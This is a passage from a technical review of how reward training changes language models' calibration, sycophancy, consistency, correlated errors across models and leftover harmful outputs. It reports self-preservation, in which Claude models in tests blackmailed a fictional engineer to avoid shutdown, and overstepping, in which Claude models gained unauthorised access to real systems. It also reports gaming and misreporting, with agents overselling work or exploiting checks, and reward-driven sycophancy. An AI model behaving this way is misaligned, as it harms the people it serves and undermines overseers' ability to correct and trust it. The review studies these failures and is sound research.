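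Much of that increase came from the chat format. For three pairs, Huang and colleagues gave the tuned model the same bare prompt as the pretrained one. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones, but dropping the chat format removed 49% to 85% of the increase. They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but these counts don't support that conclusion. Averaging over tokens may also inflate the tuned models' measured confidence if their replies contain more predictable filler.

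Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward has less consistent effects. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, their measure of overconfidence, which uses only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose by 11 points. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that entropy fell steadily, mainly because the model became more confident in high-reward answers. But when Yu, Niu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement on factual questions in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), ordinary correctness training changed the average ECE of three models by at most 0.013.

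*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about post-training as a whole. It found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions on all three measures of confidence it used. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the ECE of Qwen3-8B rise from 0.042 to 0.400. The evidence better supports the claim that pretrained models are usually calibrated in the answers they sample, and that preference training usually damages this, than the broader claim that post-training ruins calibration.

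### What agreement is worth after collapse

Users often sample several answers to the same question and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. The 70% example shows how this can fail. Suppose half of the questions a model receives are of the kind in that example, and the model always answers the other half correctly. An auditor draws ten samples per question at temperature 1 and trusts unanimous answers.

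| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A on the uncertain questions | 70% | 99.2% |
| Uncertain questions with ten identical answers | 3% | 92% |
| Accuracy of all sampled answers | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 99% | 86% |

Before post-training, unanimous answers showed which questions the model could answer. Afterwards, a unanimous answer is barely more reliable than any other. A system that sent a question to a human reviewer whenever the model's answers disagreed would have caught 97% of the uncertain questions before post-training, but would catch only about 8% after. Overall accuracy has gone up, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the model had become safer to rely on.

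Real models fall between these extremes. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each confident error, the tuned models gave the same false answer every time in 68% of cases. Much of this is because they chose errors that already had a high probability. More worryingly, they report that the AUROC of semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement in meaning, fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which would make agreement almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. But Yu and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on one of the same question sets with their starting models, which included an instruction-tuned Llama. The loss evidently depends on the model and the test.

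On hard questions, a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science problems. On the problems where its samples agreed most, a Qwen model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, and a Llama model's was right 28.6% of the time. The Llama model was more accurate on the problems where its samples agreed least.

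Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. Because the weights were the same in both modes, this effect comes from how the model runs, not from a training stage. Reasoning partly made up for it by leaving 2.7 times fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong.

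Two methods recover some of the lost information. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than the pretrained version, so rephrasing a question may reveal uncertainty that resampling the same wording misses. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a reference to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

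### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

By 2023 there was some evidence that a model's stated confidence could be more accurate than its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to list several possible answers before giving a confidence score. With a temperature correction, these scores were generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often reducing expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half.

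Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained stated confidence directly. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. In the 70% example, answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average. Answering A with 99% confidence earns 0.41, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The optimal policy always says A and always says 70%. Its samples still agree completely, but its words now carry the uncertainty.

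Some scoring rules would encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given at 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would receive 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

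Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
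| Correctness reward, plus a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it gave every answer 100% confidence. The pretrained model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, even though pretrained models' samples are usually well calibrated. This difference between stated confidence and samples may be one reason studies disagree about whether post-training helps. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

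Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with this method, which left their model about four points below ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics. Their alternative rewards the answer only for correctness, and rewards the stated confidence for being close to a blend of that answer's correctness and the success rate across the whole group of samples. It matched GRPO's average accuracy, at about 60%, and reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 before training to 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the network directly instead of training the model to write it, and reports further gains in both accuracy and calibration.

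Calibration depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29, while two other standard algorithms and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation all produced 0.04 or less.

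For example, suppose the true probability of an event is 80% and the group contains two predictions, 75% and 85%. The 85% prediction scores 0.125 higher when the event happens and 0.511 lower when it doesn't. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these differences almost exactly cancel, as they should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. Because the higher prediction scores better four times out of five, training then keeps pushing the prediction up.

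Stated confidence also has weaknesses. Damani and colleagues' model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21. Yu and colleagues found that stated confidence varied between replies that gave the same answer in different words. They instead trained agreement between samples, rewarding correct samples for matching one another and wrong samples for differing. This cut average ECE by 35% to 57% from the starting models, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose. Reward training can therefore make agreement more informative too.

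Contested questions of value have no answer key, but a developer could train the model to estimate how people's opinions divide and score its estimates against a survey. A model trained this way could recommend the same one of two treatments every time and still tell a patient that 7 of 25 physicians would choose the other.

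## When consistent behaviour helps safety and when it does not

A model that answers a question the same way every time is easier to test and correct than one whose answers vary. But if that answer is wrong, everyone who asks the question gets the same mistake. Whether consistency makes a model safer depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### The case for predictability

Suppose two models each give bad advice in 10% of their replies. The varied model has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers a prompt, while the consistent model always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. A tester needs only one sample to learn whether the consistent model fails on a particular prompt. With the varied model, the tester needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

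Fixes are easier to check for the same reason. After retraining the consistent model, a developer can resend a prompt that used to fail, and one good reply is strong evidence that the fix worked on that prompt. One good reply from the varied model would be weak evidence, because that model already replied well nine times out of ten before retraining. Consistency also makes a written specification easier to enforce, since a developer can check whether the model follows a rule on a given prompt from a single reply.

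This saving doesn't extend to untried prompts. With one sample from each of 1,000 prompts, a tester can estimate either model's overall failure rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Sampling 100 prompts ten times each gives the same error for the varied model but triples it for the consistent one, because the repeats add no information. The tester can skip the repeats but still has to find the prompts that cause failures. A model that merely looks consistent may also fail at a rate too low for ordinary tests to detect.

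### Random and systematic errors

Taking a majority vote among several samples removes random errors. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on every yes-or-no question, independently from one sample to the next. A majority of 11 samples is then wrong only if at least six of them are, which happens about 0.03% of the time. If the model is instead always wrong on 10% of the questions, all 11 samples repeat the mistake and voting gains nothing. Between these extremes, the benefit depends on how the errors cluster:

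| Where the errors fall | Wrong with one sample | Wrong with a majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every question | 10% | 0.03% |
| 40% chance on a quarter of questions | 10% | 6.2% |
| 60% chance on a sixth of questions | 10% | 12.6% |
| Certain on a tenth of questions | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, voting makes the model worse, because the wrong answer is the more common one on the hard questions.

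Training that only sharpened the model's existing preferences would have the same effect as a vote with unlimited samples. It would remove all the errors in the first two rows, but in the third row the model would still get a sixth of the questions wrong every time. Reward training can do better, because a correct reward also reinforces right answers that the model seldom gives, but a mistaken reward can turn an occasional error into a constant one.

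### When the reward favours agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, is a well-studied case of a mistaken reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reward training increases it. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let m_agree be the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's agreeing replies, and m_correct the same average over its corrections. At the training optimum,

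new odds of agreeing = old odds × m_agree / m_correct

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply gets 0.1 more reward than every correction. At β = 0.1 the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and at β = 0.01 it agrees 99.98% of the time. If the reference model never agreed, the trained model would never agree either.

When β is small, training can favour a type of reply that earns less reward on average. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while 99% of agreeing replies earn 0.4 and the other 1%, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 1.0. Corrections earn more on average, and training at β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 19%. But the rate rises to 32% at β = 0.1 and to almost 100% at β = 0.01, because a smaller β gives more weight to the few top-scoring replies. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model, at β = 1, would conclude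 that the reward discourages flattery.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to the people who compare replies. Consider pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing replies receive a higher reward on average exactly when raters favour them on average, measured in log-odds. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies.

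To see how common the problem is, the researchers added false beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several replies per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the selected answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

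The same optimisation can make a model reliably give honest replies to most prompts and sycophantic replies to a large minority. The experiment selected among replies instead of training a model, but the RLHF version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. Consistency tests can easily miss sycophancy, because a model that agrees with everyone may give a steady, accurate answer whenever the prompt states no belief.

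Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts β · ln(m_agree/m_correct) from the reward of each agreeing reply whenever that quantity is positive. In the first example, the correction is 0.1, which equals the unfair advantage. They haven't trained a model with this correction, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including subtle agreement through selective framing.

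### Rare, enormous reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the KL penalty can fail completely to protect against reward errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

They write the reward as R = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A tail is heavy if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. They prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

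The proof constructs such a policy, which copies the reference model almost all the time but with a small probability gives an answer whose reward exceeds some huge threshold t. If that probability is 10/t, these answers contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and for a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t).

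| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme answers. If the true value V has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model cannot have a much higher average V, so the extra reward comes from error. Such a policy would also look almost the same as the reference model in ordinary tests.

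The theorem implies that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value at the optimum grows without limit as β shrinks. In that case, strong reward pressure is beneficial even though the reward is imperfect.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences that the larger model overrated. If 1% of replies had been the best sequence they found, KL divergence would have increased by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

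These reward models are old and small, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues think future sources of reward could have heavier tails. They also note that real errors are probably not independent of true value, so the encouraging theorem may not apply. On the other hand, they point out that the catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may never find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as the pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR, rules out this particular failure, although a faulty check can still reward wrong answers.

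A reward model can also mislead without a heavy tail. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas, summarises a 2025 proof that a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still have a harmful optimal policy, even with a penalty. This is possible whenever some harmful way of answering is rare enough in the data. One example is harmful instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers make up one in a million training examples, overrating them by 100 points raises the average error by only 0.0001. Even if the reference model gives them just as rarely, a KL penalty with a small β would barely discourage them, as an earlier calculation showed.

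This worst-case result shows that a dangerous reward model could fit the data, not that training is likely to produce one. Even so, a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data cannot guarantee that the policy's consistent behaviour is good.

### Does each objective leave its own kind of fault?

In 2026 alignment researchers debated a broader claim, that each training objective leads to its own characteristic kind of misalignment:

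| What training rewards | Expected fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text (pretraining and SFT) | Human vices | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
| Human approval (RLHF and DPO) | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check (RLVR) | Doing anything that passes | Agents that hack real systems to complete a task |
| Approval from another language model | Trickery | Agents that oversell their work or hide its problems |

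On this view, a model trained with several objectives might behave consistently within each kind of situation but very differently from one kind to another. For example, it might exploit loopholes in tasks that look automatically graded and oversell its work in tasks that look like they will be judged by another model. Testers would then learn little about its behaviour on one kind of task by testing it on the other.

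Recent incidents fit parts of this account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while being tested without their usual cyber safeguards. It attributes these cases to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem resembles the fault expected from automatic checks, but that does not establish which training stage caused it.

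Critics reply that three of the four rows describe the same problem, an imperfect evaluator standing in for what the developer wants, and that only imitation is really different. Human and model approval are also hard to separate, because human raters often follow written rubrics and can be fooled by work that only looks successful. Proponents accept that distillation blurs the categories further, since a student trained by imitation can pick up loophole-seeking from a teacher trained with RLVR.

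One objection concerns tasks graded by both an automatic check and a model judge. The judge would reject a crude loophole, and the check would reject a persuasive but broken program. Any remaining faults would have to pass both, so they would be rarer but harder to catch. Researchers could test this by examining whether failures on such tasks are a mixture of loopholes and trickery or a separate kind.

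The evidence for the claim is mostly famous incidents that people matched to training objectives afterwards. It is a reasonable guide to what to test for, but nobody has shown in a controlled experiment that changing the objective changes the kind of fault.

### From familiar prompts to new situations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude models in earlier tests had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model had to act as an agent with tools, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from pretraining, including fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than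 Claude, which suggests that the good behaviour was partly tied to a familiar setting.

Training Claude on dilemmas similar to those in three misbehaviour tests made it more consistent by the usual measure, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. About 10,000 examples of Claude declining to misbehave reduced its average misbehaviour rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

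A very different dataset worked better, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model never has to choose whether to misbehave. With 3 million tokens, it matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

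These experiments used older Claude models and automated audits, so they do not prove that the improvement extends to every new situation. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in general. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show only that good transfer is possible with the right data.

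They also help to interpret Dierking and colleagues' finding that a one-sided default spread easily to questions about work and family. Those questions were on new topics but had the same format as the training questions. Moving from chat to acting with tools is a much bigger change, so consistency across topics is weak evidence that behaviour will stay the same when a model uses tools.

Developers can increasingly automate the repair of a fault once they have a test for it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of alignment failure, including privacy violations, and for each one found training methods that improved the target benchmarks without reducing capabilities. This supports the claim that measurable faults can be corrected. But Kutasov and colleagues' results show why a better score on the target benchmark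 is not enough, and why developers should withhold some tests from the people or models designing the fix.

Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal whether its good behaviour has a general basis, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Many copies and similar models

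Consistency creates another risk when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask a model the same question. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 100, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If the model always gives the same answer, and that answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 100. But there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 clinics get the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

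Using different models would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

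The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also includes questions that only one gets wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 5%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. That is 3% of all questions, or a fifth of the 15% on which at least one is wrong. In this example, a second model would still catch many errors, but fewer than if the errors were independent.

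Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to screen job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would be about 0.3%. Not all of these rejections are errors, because firms that judged applicants perfectly for the same job would all reject the same 75%. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason.

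Whether models also share opinions and ideas is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a set of responses from the original study, covering 43 models. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. The answers were therefore concentrated, but around a single metaphor rather than two.

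Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so its similarity scores were bound to look high. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% exceeded the paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but a smaller one. Schaeffer and colleagues add that people might favour the river too, and that the original paper had no human answers for comparison.

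*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compares answers from people and 23 open models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between different people's answers to the same prompt, 0.750 between different models' answers and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The human sample was small, with about three answers per prompt, and the models' answers were four times as long. The gap between one model and a group of people remained when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, but they did not report the same check for different models. In these results, switching models added some variety, though less than asking another person.

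Models may also differ in ways that matter little for safety. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. They scored each measure from 0, where answers from different models are as far apart as random pairs of answers, to 1, where they are as close as repeated answers from one model. Overall meaning scored 0.905, but exact wording scored 0.341 and the way answers open scored 0.115. A user who consults two models may therefore see different phrasing and layout and mistake the two answers for independent judgements.

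Among 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026, Qiu and colleagues found that each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 that did. Whole answers became 10% closer in meaning, but 10% further apart when compared sentence by sentence. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes, preference training also brought the models closer in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared data may explain part of this.

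These studies measure similarity on harmless open-ended requests, so they don't show whether models share harmful behaviour. The evidence on shared errors is more worrying, because developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistakes. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be right.

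## What remains of harmful answers after training

Developers use reward training to make harmful answers rarer. The target formulas derived earlier predict how rare these answers would become if training worked perfectly. At any given β, they would be much rarer under the mode-seeking penalty. Real training stops well short of these targets because the policy receives few corrections for bad answers once it seldom gives them.

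### What the two targets leave behind

Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully 1% of the time. The harmful answer earns a reward of 0 and every other answer earns 1. Under the usual reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1, the target formula multiplies the weight of each safe answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and leaves the weight of the harmful answer unchanged. The harmful answer's target probability is

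0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 · e¹⁰) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 2.2 million. Under a forward-KL penalty with the same β, the harmful answer gets β · 0.01/Λ and the safe answers together get β · 0.99/(Λ − 1). These add up to 1 when Λ is about 1.099, so the harmful answer's probability is

0.1 · 0.01 / 1.099 ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 1,100. In a billion such requests, a policy at the reverse-KL target would give about 460 harmful answers, and a policy at the forward-KL target would give about 910,000. The gap widens as β falls:

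| β | Harmful answer under a reverse-KL penalty | Harmful answer under a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the harmful answer about 10³⁹ times rarer under the reverse-KL penalty, but only about nine times rarer under the forward-KL penalty. This is because the answer's probability falls exponentially as β shrinks under reverse KL, but only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL.

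The table exaggerates the difference between the penalties. β multiplies a different quantity in each, so using the same β doesn't make them equally strong. A developer could get 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ from the forward-KL penalty by setting β to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The two targets would then be identical in this example, since both keep the safe answers in their original proportions.

The reverse-KL and forward-KL penalties have different effects once safe answers earn different rewards. Suppose half of the safe answers earn 1 and the other half earn 0.9. With a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1, the probability of the harmful answer falls to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the safe answers that earn 0.9 keep 27% of the probability. If the developer lowers β under the forward-KL penalty until the harmful answer is equally rare, those safe answers keep only 0.03%.

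This happens because the reverse-KL formula penalises a large shortfall in reward far more than a small one. Relative to the best answers, it makes an answer that falls short by 1 about 22,000 times less likely, and one that falls short by 0.1 only 2.7 times less likely. Under the forward-KL penalty, the factors are about 30,000 and 3,000. So for harm that the reward clearly identifies, the mode-seeking reverse-KL penalty is the better choice in theory, even for a developer who also wants variety among the safe answers. But neither of GX-Chen and colleagues' target formulas reduces the harmful answer's probability to zero.

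These results assume that the reward model classifies every harmful answer correctly. Suppose it misclassifies one harmful answer in a thousand as safe and gives it a reward of 1. Such answers start at a probability of one in 100,000, and training with either penalty does not reduce that probability at any value of β, because they receive the same reward as safe answers. At β = 0.1 under the reverse-KL penalty, they would outnumber the correctly classified harmful answers by 22 to 1.

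### Why training stops short

A training run would have to be very large to reach a target like one in 2.2 million. A run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts and passes through the whole set ten times produces 800,000 answers. If every answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the run produces 0.8 harmful answers on average and has a 45% chance of producing none. If only one prompt carries that risk, the run samples just 80 answers to it, and the chance that any of them is harmful is less than one in 10,000.

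Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the policy samples it. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, when training raises the probability of other answers or lowers that of similar ones. As the policy improves, it samples fewer bad answers, so direct corrections become rare.

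The shortage would slow training even if the algorithm could calculate the exact gradient at every step. Take one harmful answer and one safe answer, each with its own logit, and maximise average reward with no penalty. As in the earlier calculation with two correct answers, each tenfold cut in the bad answer's probability takes about ten times as long as the last. Suppose the first cut, from 1% to 0.1%, takes 100 steps:

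| Harmful answer's probability | Total steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,100 |
| One in a million | 111,000 |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ (reverse-KL target at β = 0.1) | 242,000 |
| 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ (reverse-KL target at β = 0.01) | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

The reverse-KL penalty slows the end of training further, because it cancels more of the reward difference as the policy approaches its target. Real algorithms also work from samples. In GRPO, a single harmful answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −2.6, which strongly reduces its probability, but such groups almost never occur once harmful answers are rare.

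A policy with a forward-KL penalty would get close to its target much sooner. This penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it keeps pushing the harmful answer's logit up at a rate of about β times 1%, however rarely the policy now gives that answer. The reward pushes the logit down at a rate equal to the answer's current probability. The two balance when that probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, and in the imaginary run the policy would settle there within a few hundred steps. After 10,000 steps, a policy with the reverse-KL penalty would at best have reached about one in 90,000, which is about 80 times rarer than under the forward-KL penalty, although the two targets differ by a factor of 2,000.

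Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a task small enough for exact calculation. They gave DistilGPT2, a very small language model, the prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Training with two standard algorithms, RLOO and PPO, cut the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first but barely reduced it after that.

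These runs had no KL penalty, so their target gave bad outputs zero probability, and any probability that remained must have come from the training process. A method that deliberately sampled bad outputs during training left them with a much lower probability, with almost the same average reward. A developer watching only the average reward could not have told the runs apart. Such a small difference in reward is expected, since removing a harmful answer with a probability of one in 100,000 raises the average reward in the earlier example by only 0.00001.

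A two-token task leaves out much of what happens in a large model, including how training on some requests changes the replies to others. A network that learns to refuse several hundred requests for help with weapons will probably refuse many others too, without ever sampling a harmful reply to them. Because of these shared weights, the probability of harmful replies can fall much faster than the two-answer calculation suggests. Shared weights can also raise that probability, since a network that learns to give fuller and more confident replies may become slightly more likely to give full and confident harmful ones.

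DPO can also lack examples of harmful answers, but its examples come from the preference data rather than the policy's own samples. It can therefore make a harmful answer less likely even if the policy would never sample it, provided that the data contain an example. Zhao and colleagues warn that DPO may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing or scarce in the data. SFT on refusals has no examples of bad answers, and reduces their probability only by raising that of the refusals.

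### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much harmful output remains after safety training in five open models. The researchers gave the models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

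They first took one answer per request with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
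| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about five of 313 requests under greedy decoding and to about 232 under repeated sampling. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the count rose from one to 56.

The greedy results are also a poor guide to how the models compare under repeated sampling. Phi-4 looked only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave one answer, but after 10,000 samples it had given harmful answers to less than half as many requests as either. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. A buyer who chose between those two using the usual single-answer test could therefore have picked the model that gives harmful answers to more requests when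 sampled many times.

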